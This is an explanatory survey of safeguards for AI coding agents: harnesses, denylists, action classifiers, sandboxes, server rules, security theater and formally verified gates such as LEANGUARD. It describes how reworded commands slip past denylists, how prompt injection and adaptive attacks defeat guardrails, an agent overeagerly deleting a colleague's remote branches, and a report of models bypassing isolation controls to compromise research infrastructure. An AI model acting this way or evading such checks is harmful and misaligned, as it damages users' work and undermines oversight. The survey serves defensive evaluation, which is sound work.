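# Load-bearing and decorative safeguards in deployed AI agents: what shows that a safeguard works

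## Agents, safeguards and the question of what would happen without them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It reads files, runs commands, contacts other computers and uses the results to choose its next step, often with nobody watching. The companies that sell agents add safeguards, which are anything placed in or around an agent to stop, limit or flag harmful actions. Some safeguards change what the agent does, but others could be removed without changing its behavior, even though users believe they are protected. A dialog box or a line in a settings file looks the same whether or not it has any effect, so telling the two kinds apart requires evidence about what happens when the safeguard is absent or under strain.

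Coding agents are the best-documented kind of agent, and a routine task shows the problem. A software team keeps its program's files and their history in a shared store called a repository, and works on parallel versions of the program called branches. Local branches are on a developer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that the whole team uses. Old branches pile up over time. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A developer asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the local ones.

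### How text becomes an action

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions and applies permission rules. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examine the source code of eleven coding agents and describe an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

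In the branch example, the harness first sends the model the developer's request, any standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here a command that lists branches. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The next reply contains the deletion command, but nobody's work has been affected yet. The command still has to pass through ordinary software before the server removes the branches, and most safeguards are located along that path.

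*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats the model's weights and the environment the model acts on as outside the harness. The second exclusion matters here because one of the firmest safeguards is on the server, which is part of that environment.

### The path of one deletion

Written instructions are the earliest safeguard. A team can put "never delete remote branches" in a file that the harness shows the model at the start of every session. The model will probably comply, and the instruction may well prevent most accidents, but it works only if the model follows it. Gertler and colleagues class such guidance as context that the model can see, not as an enforced rule. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation on permissions, where it explains that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude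 Code allows.

Next the harness compares the proposed command with its lists. A denylist holds commands that the agent may never run, and an allowlist holds those it may run without asking. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the denylist takes precedence and a person or a second model decides on anything that is on neither list. A match on the denylist is a real barrier, since the harness does not run the command. But the harness matches only the wording of a command, and many differently worded commands can have the same harmful effect. Anthropic warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program" it names. A rule that denies an entire tool is stronger, because Claude Code removes the tool from the model's view and the model cannot call it.

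An allowlist only exempts commands from later checks, so a careless entry can disable a safeguard further down the path. When a user turns on Claude Code's auto mode, the harness drops allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because those rules would let what Anthropic calls "the commands most capable of causing damage" bypass the reviewing model. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizeable minority of internal users at OpenAI had rules allowing every command that began with the name of one common programming language.

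A command on neither list may lead to an approval prompt, a request for a person's permission before the command runs. The command waits while the prompt is open, but any further protection depends on whether the developer reads and understands the prompt. Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many should have been refused.

An action classifier is a model that decides, in place of a person, whether a proposed action may run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier does not check file reads, or file edits inside the project folder, but it does check a branch deletion because that is a shell command. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving an action. The classifier should refuse the branch deletion,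 since the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible. A refusal blocks the command as firmly as a denylist would, but the classifier will sometimes misjudge an action, and the agent can try another route after a refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and calls a human.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. The operating system enforces the sandbox while a command runs, regardless of how the command is worded or how a model judges it. But a sandbox limits where the agent can act, and the agent has good reason to reach the server that holds the old branches.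 Codex keeps the network off by default, so the sandbox would block an attempt to delete remote branches, and the agent would need approval. In Claude Code on Linux, once somebody has allowed the repository's server, commands that push changes to it work from inside the sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation, and a deletion can reach the server the same way. Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default and covers only shell commands. If it cannot start, commands run without it unless the user has changed a setting.

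Gertler and colleagues use this gap to argue that a sandbox and a permission system fail independently. A perfectly isolated process can still destroy something within its permitted area, and no approval rule can contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. If a product description mentions only a "security layer", users can't tell which of these failures they are exposed to.

The last safeguard is access rights on the outside system. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository's owners can write a rule for chosen branches that, by default, blocks their deletion but does not apply to the repository's administrators. An agent on a developer's machine usually acts with that developer's credentials, so the same rule stops an agent working for a junior colleague but not one working for a team lead with administrator rights. Giving the agent its own restricted rights avoids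 this problem. GitHub's Copilot coding agent can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, so it cannot change a colleague's work on other branches, regardless of the model's output. Every route to a remote branch ends at the server, so a rule there covers them all (security engineers call this complete mediation). On the developer's machine, a control on one path to a file does not automatically cover another, as the University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code.

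Few agents have all of these. Among the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Codex combines policy rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox on three operating systems, while Aider, an open-source agent, asks for confirmation but has no sandbox. The developers of Pi, another of the eleven, left the sandbox out on purpose, arguing in their documentation that a partial one inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That danger is real, whether or not leaving the sandbox out was the right decision.

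### Load-bearing and decorative

Let *H*₁ be the rate of harmful actions with a safeguard in place, and *H*₀ the rate without it, with everything else unchanged. The safeguard is load-bearing under those conditions if *H*₀ is measurably higher than *H*₁. It is decorative if the two rates are about the same but people still rely on it.

Whether a safeguard works depends on what would have happened without it, so counting blocked commands can't replace a counterfactual test. Suppose the classifier refuses to let the agent delete a branch that GitHub would have protected anyway. The log shows a success, but the branch was never in danger. The count can also understate a safeguard's effect. If a rule has removed a tool from the model's view, the log shows no blocked attempts, though the rule may be the only reason there were none.

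Testing safeguards one at a time can mislead when they overlap. If the classifier and GitHub's rule would each have stopped the deletion, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks decorative, but with both removed the branch is deleted. "Everything else" therefore includes the other safeguards, and an administrator who discards both because each test showed no effect has made a mistake that neither test could reveal.

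Chen and Lin use "load-bearing" more loosely, to describe a safeguard's role in the design rather than whether it works. They apply it to denylists because people approve nearly everything they are asked about, which leaves the system relying on the list. But they found that most of the denylists they collected from public projects could not fully block the operations they were aimed at. This does not make the lists decorative in every setting, because a list's effect depends on the agent, the task and the threat.

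Whether a safeguard is load-bearing depends on the agent, the task and the surrounding software. A rule that blocks deletions makes little difference if the model always checks before deleting anything, but it may become essential when the company swaps in a bolder model. Similarly, a rule about branches has no effect while the agent is summarising documents. The surrounding software can matter a great deal. Gertler and colleagues relay a report from OpenAI about internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which its models bypassed isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and outside systems. Those evaluations ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. In a test built after the incident, the models' measured tendency to attack systems outside their assignment could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and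 system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). So large a drop suggests that something in the package was load-bearing in that test, but the harness and prompt changed together, so the result doesn't show which part.

As for threats, Anthropic separates four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeagerness.** The agent understands the goal and goes further than the user would approve, for instance by deleting remote branches because they seemed to be in the way.
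- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges what its action will affect and takes a colleague's branch for its own.
- **Injected instructions.** Somebody has planted text in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows it in place of the user's request. The usual name is prompt injection.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

A deny rule against the usual form of the deletion command can be load-bearing against honest mistakes, because a confused agent will write the command in that form. The same rule may be decorative against an attacker who chooses the wording. Chen and Lin assume an attacker who knows the deny list and dictates the agent's commands, so their results apply far more to injected instructions than to accidents.

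Attacks can be easier to stop than an agent's own overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate agent that rules on requests to act outside the Codex sandbox, on artificial cases sorted by threat. It correctly refused 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of those that came from injected instructions, perhaps because an obviously hostile request is easier to recognise than a helpful one that goes a step too far. The higher figure covers attacks that run foreign code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the additional misses not to be serious. They also say that Auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, which could word a request innocently or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

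### What the error rates measure

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that a safeguard lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and reported a false-negative rate of 17%, or about nine misses. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, the false-positive rate was 0.4%, or about 40 needless refusals. The set of 52 includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing.

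Nine misses in 52 is also a small sample. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone might have moved a result, using a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For nine in 52, the standard Wilson formula gives a miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. For 40 in 10,000, the interval is only 0.3% to 0.5%. Neither interval accounts for the chance that next year's agents will make different mistakes.

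The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attacks that reach their goal, and it measures the whole system. Suppose a test uses 100 planted instructions, each to delete a branch. The model ignores 80 and proposes the deletion in the other 20, of which the classifier blocks 15, so five branches are deleted. The attack success rate is 5%, while the classifier's false-negative rate is five in 20, or 25%. Without the classifier, the attack success rate would have been 20%, so the classifier was load-bearing in this test despite its misses. If the model were replaced with one that ignored all 100 instructions, the attack success rate would be zero with or without the classifier, even though the classifier would be just as accurate as before.

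Some of the published evidence on what safeguards contribute comes from formal proofs that a rule always holds, experiments that switch a safeguard off, and mutation tests that plant a fault to see whether any check detects it. Other evidence comes from trials of human and automated reviewers, benchmarks and staged attacks, records of vulnerabilities and incidents, and the documents that auditors accept.

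## Security theater: measures that reassure without protecting

People relied on decorative safeguards long before AI agents existed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier named them in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, writing that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" and calling these "nothing more than security theater" (quoted in *Security Theater*, an entry on Barry Popik's website of word histories).

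### Feeling secure and being secure

Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)*, separates the feeling of security from the reality. The reality is how likely a harm is and how far a countermeasure lowers that likelihood. The feeling is a person's psychological reaction to both the risk and the countermeasure. Either can exist without the other, which gives four combinations, shown here for a developer who doesn't want an agent to delete a colleague's remote branch.

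| | The branch is safe | The branch is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer feels safe** | The server blocks deletions, and the developer knows it | The developer trusts a denylist that misses the command |
| **The developer feels unsafe** | The server blocks deletions, but the developer doesn't know and reads every command anxiously | Nothing blocks deletions, and the developer knows it and watches the agent |

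Theater produces the top right-hand cell. Schneier thinks people end up there for several reasons, many involving mental shortcuts that lead them to misjudge how likely or serious a risk is. But in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)* he says a lack of information can always explain mistakes about how well a countermeasure works. If he is right, better evidence should correct those mistakes.

*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes a maternity ward that put radio tags on newborns' ankles and alarms on the doors. Abductors had taken about 233 babies in the United States over 22 years, roughly one in 375,000 births, and Schneier concluded that the tags were mainly there to calm mothers. At that rate the tags can't prevent many abductions, but they may still prevent some. Schneier doesn't compare wards with and without tags, which would help show whether they do. If the tags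 prevent even a few abductions, they are load-bearing, though they may not be worth the money.

### Why theater persists

Schneier (2008) argues in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* that people correct a false sense of security when they see enough successes and failures to draw a conclusion. Burglaries are common, so people can soon tell from crime figures if a burglar alarm is useless. If no terrorist attacks happened before or after a new antiterrorism system was introduced, nobody can tell whether it works.

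A developer who uses a coding agent may be in much the same position. Suppose the agent destroys something important in one session out of 1,000. A developer who runs 200 sessions in a year has an 82% chance of never seeing it happen. A safeguard that halved the risk would raise that chance to 90%, so a year without an incident is almost no evidence that the safeguard helped.

Buyers also struggle to tell which security products work. Schneier's *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007) compares their position to George Akerlof's account of the used-car trade, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality. Owners of the best cars then withdraw them, the average falls, and the process repeats. Schneier's example is Secustick, a memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Tweakers.net found that it had no such feature and didn't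 encrypt the data. Schneier admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival product was any better. Reviewers of intrusion-detection software compared products by the number of attack patterns they recognised, because that was easy to count. Warranties, independent tests and audit criteria can help buyers, but a complex product takes so long to test that the seller may have replaced it by the time the results arrive.

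Visible measures also protect the people who would take the blame. *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things* (Schneier, 2007) discusses the Boston police, who shut down parts of the city in January 2007 because they mistook blinking cartoon advertisements for bombs. Schneier argues that an officer who misses a bomb in an ordinary backpack can expect sympathy, while one who misses a device with wires and flashing lights can expect to lose the job. He makes a similar point about the hospital tags, which would help the hospital in front of a jury even if they did little to protect the babies. A company that deploys agents may likewise value a confirmation box because it shows, after an accident, that a human approved the action.

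### The airport tests

In June 2015, ABC News reported that Department of Homeland Security investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). The screeners worked for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is part of the same department. The figure came from officials briefed on the results, and government officials confirmed it to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The government classifies the results, so the public has the figure only through the press.

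In April and May 2015, the testers carried inoperable handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In *TSA: Security Gaps*, Roth (2015), the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, told a House committee that the tests covered eight airports (ABC had reported dozens) and that the results were consistent across all of them. He blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said his team "found layers of security simply missing". ABC reported that in one test a metal detector sounded, but the pat-down that followed missed the fake explosive.

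A spokesperson for the department replied that such numbers never look good out of context. In 2013 the TSA's then head had dismissed earlier testers as "super terrorists" with inside knowledge of its protocols, but Roth's testers in 2015 were auditors with no special knowledge or training. Although the sample was small, 67 misses in 70 tests gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 88% to 99% for the miss rate. A more serious limit is that the testers hid everything on their bodies, so the miss rate may be different for weapons in luggage.

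Later rounds went somewhat better, judging by public information. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) published a short summary that reports vulnerabilities but gives no failure rate. A source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that a suggested failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark", while Washington Free Beacon's *DHS Investigation* cites a CBS News figure of over 70%. The most recent audit dates from November 2025. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, it raised serious concerns, but the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders.

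The TSA was screening more than 1.8 million passengers a day, but years of routine operation did not reveal the problem to the public because the agency can count only the weapons it finds. If a screener misses a gun whose owner has no plan to use it, the plane lands safely and nobody records a failure. Investigators who plant weapons know how many there were, so they can calculate a false-negative rate. Researchers have since planted dangerous commands in agents' approval prompts for the same reason.

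A planted threat is informative only if the people being tested don't know it is a test. The TSA's local staff ran covert tests, and when a contractor repeated them at 40 airports, the screeners did worse. GAO found that seven of the ten airports it contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The TSA also had X-ray machines that showed screeners false images of weapons, but in one year nearly 14% of airports submitted no results from them. The agency said this was partly because the function had been switched off on some machines during a change of equipment.

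Evidence alone did not fix the checkpoints, either. Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* quotes Roth saying that the 2015 result did not surprise the TSA, whose internal tests had produced similar results. GAO's 2019 report *Aviation Security* found that the agency still had not set a timetable for addressing the vulnerabilities its tests uncovered.

Even a 95% miss rate doesn't prove that a checkpoint is decorative, because the checkpoint may deter some attackers from trying. Tests with planted weapons can't measure this deterrence, since the investigators who carry them always try to get through.

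### Reassurance and deterrence

Peter Glaskowsky defended security theater in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (CNET, 2008), arguing that many people would not have flown without visible checkpoints. Schneier had already come to accept some theater. In a 2007 essay he concluded that it was probably right to post soldiers with unloaded guns in airports after the September 11 attacks, because they reassured a frightened public. He also defended tamper-resistant drug packaging, which is easy to defeat but brought an exaggerated fear of poisoning closer to the small real risk. This defence applies only where fear exceeds the risk, and he still thought theater was usually a bad trade-off. In *Beyond Security Theater* he prefers that authorities reassure people by behaving calmly.

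Reassurance could help users of AI agents too, since a developer may be too nervous to delegate useful work even though the server's rules already limit the damage. But Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, which doesn't suggest excessive fear. Reassuring developers can also add danger, unlike reassuring airline passengers, because a calmer developer may give the agent wider permissions or stop reading its commands.

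Deterrence carries over less well to AI agents. It requires somebody who notices the check, fears getting caught and changes plans. An agent that has confused two branches has no bad intention to abandon, and it can't see a dialog box that the harness shows only to the user. A warning in the agent's instructions might change its behavior, but a warning that does so is load-bearing, not theater. The people who plant instructions in web pages can be deterred in principle, though they can usually try again with little effort or risk.

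### Theater in AI

The charge of security theater reached AI through red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its flaws. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six public exercises and 104 research papers, after an American executive order had mentioned the practice eight times. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, while crowdsourced testers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to concentrate on whatever was easy to break. All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and public reports often left out how the developer had fixed what was found. Feffer and colleagues warned of an "approval-stamping process" and concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater.

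The study criticized how companies and regulators used red-teaming, though every exercise it examined had uncovered harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The later release of the tested models doesn't prove much by itself, since developers might have fixed the faults first. The study could also use only what companies had disclosed, mostly about language models rather than agents. Practitioners have since conceded part of the point. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on work at Microsoft, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes them for focusing too narrowly on flaws in the model.

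Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* goes further and criticises guardrails themselves. A guardrail is usually a language model that a company buys to classify another model's inputs and outputs as harmful or harmless. Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models, says sellers usually test guardrails on a fixed set of prompts written to attack something else. A guardrail can therefore score well without facing anyone who is trying to beat it. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead adapted their attacks to each defence, and they broke all of them. He adds that entrants in live contests kept attacking when they met a guardrail, but they were rewarded for persistence and faced no punishment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do.

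The adaptive tests are the strongest part of his case. He is wrong to argue that a seller can't test a claim of 99% protection because there are far too many possible prompts. A representative sample can estimate a rate however large the total is. Testing the claim is hard because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Much of the rest of his case comes from private conversations and a sales story that he calls "somewhat speculative". He sells courses and red-teaming services himself, and in February 2026 he added a note admitting that he had misdescribed CaMeL, a rival kind of defence that restricts an agent's permissions.

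A guardrail that a determined attacker can defeat may still help against accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI publish miss rates for the classifiers in their coding agents, and a seller could reasonably defend a guardrail in a similar way, as partial protection with a known error rate. That defence would not justify claiming that the guardrail stops nearly every attack. For agents that run code, Schulhoff recommends a sandbox and tight permissions.

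An undated essay by Failure First, a research programme that attacks AI systems to study how they fail, describes "decorative constraints" that look like working safeguards but don't protect. The essay proposes exposing them by rephrasing the same threat, testing unfamiliar inputs, and asking which failures a monitoring dashboard could never display.

The evidence is uneven. On 942 items, a keyword filter and a language model agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.069 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If the language model's labels were right, the filter did little better than chance, but this result doesn't measure any harm that the filter let through. In another test, models controlling robots refused none of 62 adversarial scenarios. That is stronger evidence, but it concerns the models' own refusals rather than an outside safeguard.

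A third result points against the essay's conclusion that one model's safety constraint wasn't doing its job. Disguised requests succeeded against that model 52.5% of the time and plain ones 53.3%. By the essay's own test, a decorative constraint should fail when the wording changes, but this one held up about equally well in both cases. There were also only 15 plain requests, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

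### Can a false safeguard be worse than none?

Failure First claims that reassuring output from an untested monitor is worse than no monitoring, because it discourages people from investigating. An AI agent that commented on one of the programme's posts called this "false confidence". Schulhoff says that guardrails probably make their buyers overconfident. Zenko argues in *How Not to Red Team* that a security test whose findings everyone ignores can be far worse than no test.

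Whether they are right depends on how much less careful people become. Let *m* be the safeguard's false-negative rate. Let *w*₀ be the share of dangerous actions that a user catches when there is no safeguard, and *w*₁ the share the user catches among those that get past one. If the agent proposes dangerous actions equally often in both cases, the safeguard makes matters worse when

*m*(1 − *w*₁) > 1 − *w*₀.

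Suppose, using invented figures, that a wary user catches half of an agent's dangerous actions and a user who trusts a safeguard catches only a fifth. If the safeguard misses 95% of these actions, 76% would get past both it and the trusting user, compared with 50% if there were no safeguard. If it misses 17%, only about 14% would get past both, so it would be worth having despite the user's complacency. The safeguard makes things worse if it misses more than 62.5%. That threshold would be lower if the user also gave the agent more access, since the agent would then have more chances to do damage. Neither Failure First nor Schulhoff measured how far people's vigilance falls when they trust a safeguard, so the claim that a weak safeguard can leave users worse off remains plausible but untested.

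## Proofs that a rule is always enforced

A safeguard that provably blocks every action its rules forbid has a false-negative rate of zero for those actions, so a user who stops watching for them takes no extra risk. Several research groups published such safeguards for AI agents in 2026. Their proofs depend on conditions that computer scientists worked out in the early 1970s, and a correct rule is useless where those conditions fail.

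### Three requirements for an enforcing component

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, though some of them might be hostile and many could write their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against what its user is allowed to do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test. Operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, which Anderson thought made them virtually impossible to validate.

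Suppose a team adopts the rule that an agent may delete a remote branch only if the developer has named it. This rule would have prevented the deletions in the branch-cleanup incident, where the developer named no branches. But the agent can still delete unnamed branches if the harness checks only shell commands and the agent has another tool for managing the repository. If the rule is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the agent may remove it as clutter. And if the checker is a long program that tries to interpret every form a command can take, a bug may make it check only the first branch in a list. If the developer named that branch, the checker approves the command, which also deletes branches the developer didn't name.

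In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the requirement to check every access "complete mediation". They applied it to startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and were skeptical of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. For example, a developer might let an agent delete a branch, then withdraw permission because a colleague has resumed work on it. A harness that still relied on the earlier check would let the agent delete the colleague's work.

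They also explained that faults in protection mechanisms survive because normal use rarely includes attempts at improper access, so nobody notices that such an attempt would succeed. For the same reason, they advised designers to refuse by default and list what is permitted. Somebody complains when a mistake in that list blocks something harmless, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions can let an action through without anyone noticing.

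### Which rules a gate can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce some rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce. A gate here is a program that intercepts each proposed action before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. It decides based on the actions that have already taken effect, which it can't undo.

Ray treats a policy as the set of all action sequences that comply with it. A finite run of actions is a bad prefix if no continuation could make it comply. In a safety policy, every violation contains a bad prefix, so there is always an identifiable moment when the agent broke the rule. "Never delete a remote branch that the developer hasn't named" is a safety policy, because the first such deletion breaks it and no later action can undo the violation. "After deleting a branch, always tell its owner" is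 not a safety policy, because the message might still come no matter how long the owner has waited.

A gate is sound if the agent can't produce a bad prefix whatever it proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a sequence that complies. Soundness alone is easy, since a gate that blocks everything has it. Ray's main theorem says that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety policy and the gate's memory is sufficient to tell good histories from bad ones. (The theorem sets aside policies with which no sequence complies.)

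One half of the proof constructs a gate for any safety policy. The gate tracks the history and refuses only an action that would complete a bad prefix, so it prevents every violation and never refuses a compliant agent. The other half shows that a transparent gate can't enforce a policy that is not a safety policy. Some endless sequence of actions violates such a policy even though the agent could still comply after any finite number of steps. A transparent gate therefore has to allow each step, and so allows the whole violation.

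Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Once the payment has gone out, the gate can't retract it, and blocking it would obstruct an agent that was about to send the confirmation. A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce more rules, and *Kairos* (2026) describes one for AI agents. Changing the rule is often simpler. A team could require the agent to notify a branch's owner before deleting it, which is a safety policy.

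The theorem also assumes that the gate receives a true answer to every factual question in its rules. Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and payments. A daily cap on payments to each recipient needs only a counter and a reliable clock, but a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients needs something that can recognise personal information. That is usually a fallible model, and none of the 23 models that Ray tested as judges separated violations from harmless requests perfectly. If a judge misses a share *β* of violations and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for its classifier, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through would be 84%.

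Ray also shows that, in a sufficiently rich rule language, no program can always determine whether a set of rules forbids even one sequence of actions. Rules that forbid none would be decorative in every setting. The problem is as hard as determining whether a computer program will ever halt, because the rules can encode any computation. A checker can always decide the question for a narrower language in which counters only rise and each is compared with a fixed number. That language still covers spending caps, login before access, and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes permission. Even if the checker finds that the rules forbid some sequence, an agent may never attempt it.

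### LEANGUARD

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate for agents that work through a defined set of tools. They write its policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. When the agent proposes a call, software outside the agent takes a snapshot of the company's records and extracts the relevant facts, such as who owns an order. Text in a tool's output doesn't count as evidence, so a planted note claiming that the customer has agreed can't satisfy a rule that requires consent. LEANGUARD then allows the call only if:

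- at least one permit covers it
- every applicable requirement holds
- no applicable prohibition matches
- every relevant rule runs without an error, so that missing data leads to a refusal.

Rules can refer to earlier events. For example, a rule might let the agent cancel a booking only after looking it up, or modify an order only once.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decision matches the policy's mathematical meaning for every possible history. Lean checks the proof when somebody builds the policy, not during each call. The proof assumes that the extracted facts are true and that every consequential call passes through LEANGUARD (complete mediation). Under those assumptions, the agent can't make a change that the policy forbids.

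The tests of LEANGUARD used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Five Qwen models of different sizes each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: with no guard, with LEANGUARD giving only a refusal, and with LEANGUARD adding feedback that named the broken rule and suggested a remedy. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them ran.

That zero confirms that the software works as designed, forwarding only the calls it has allowed. The proof shows that *H*₁ is zero for forbidden calls, but *H*₀, the rate without the safeguard, is still unknown.

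The evidence on *H*₀ comes from the 1,390 unguarded runs, which Sankar and colleagues replayed through the policy. At least 33 forbidden calls had gone through and changed data, in 28 runs (2%). The number may be higher, because a replay can't show whether a customer had consented. LEANGUARD was therefore load-bearing in this test, but the total of 1,702 stopped calls would greatly overstate its effect, because those stops came from twice as many runs and many of the calls would have done no harm. Of the stopped calls, 551 were invalid, nearly all because the agent had tried to use tools on the customer's own device, and another 72 were due to faults in the surrounding software.

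The guard modestly reduced task completion. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 68.9% with bare refusals, a drop that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). With feedback they completed 70.9%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five (p = 0.21). These results don't show that feedback prevents the loss, because success on the shop's tasks still fell by 7.9 percentage points and small gains elsewhere offset much of that fall in the average. One of the shop's rules was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and contributed to 158 stops, which may explain part of the fall.

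A second test used DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct prompt injection from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in this deployment were allowed to read records but not change them, so much of the protection came from refusing nearly all changes. The telecom tasks are more informative because the harmless ones rarely required a change. On the telecom tasks, the success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

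### How much of a policy can become code

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked how many requirements ordinary code could enforce without relying on a model's judgement. The policies for three benchmarks placed 126 requirements on the agent, and code could enforce 93 of them (74%). The researchers also counted how often unguarded agents broke these enforceable rules, which were in the agents' instructions.

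| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements that code can enforce | Unguarded runs that broke at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 | 52% with GPT-4o, 20% with GPT-5 |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% to 39% on ordinary tasks, 62% to 78% when users tried to cause a breach |

Simple checks cover 95% of the enforceable requirements. For example, an airline's software can compare the name on a ticket with the customer's name before cancelling the ticket. Code can't enforce rules about tone, bans on invented information, some rules about the order of a conversation, or rules that need common sense. One rule that needs common sense is that an agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A company could instead use code to block compensation until the customer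 replies with the exact word "compensation", but this would deny compensation to customers who ask in any other way.

The 74% figure comes from benchmarks, and real companies' policies may differ. A language model wrote the medical policy because no suitable one existed, and excluding that policy would raise the share to 86%. A rule about fog lights also counts as much in the figure as a rule about prescriptions.

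Coding agents are probably harder to cover, because what they may do is harder to list than what an airline's booking assistant may do. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. Only five set verifiable rules for an agent across its tasks, and all five concerned agents with a narrow job, whereas they class coding agents as general-purpose.

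The breach rates are not directly comparable with the much lower 2% found by Sankar and colleagues, who counted only calls that ran and changed data. Hong and colleagues counted a run if any call would have triggered a rule, or if the agent couldn't supply a detail that the check needed. Neither figure is a rate of actual harm. Hong and colleagues did not measure breaches with the guardrails on, because the code then rejects every call that fails a check.

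Their agents completed more tasks with guardrails than without. The in-car assistant's completion rate clearly rose, from 59% to 72%, but GPT-5's increase on τ²-bench, from 68% to 70%, could easily be chance. They suggest that a refusal with an explanation stops the agent from finishing wrongly and lets it try again. LEANGUARD's feedback helped in the same way, but not enough to raise overall success above the unguarded level.

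### What a proof leaves open

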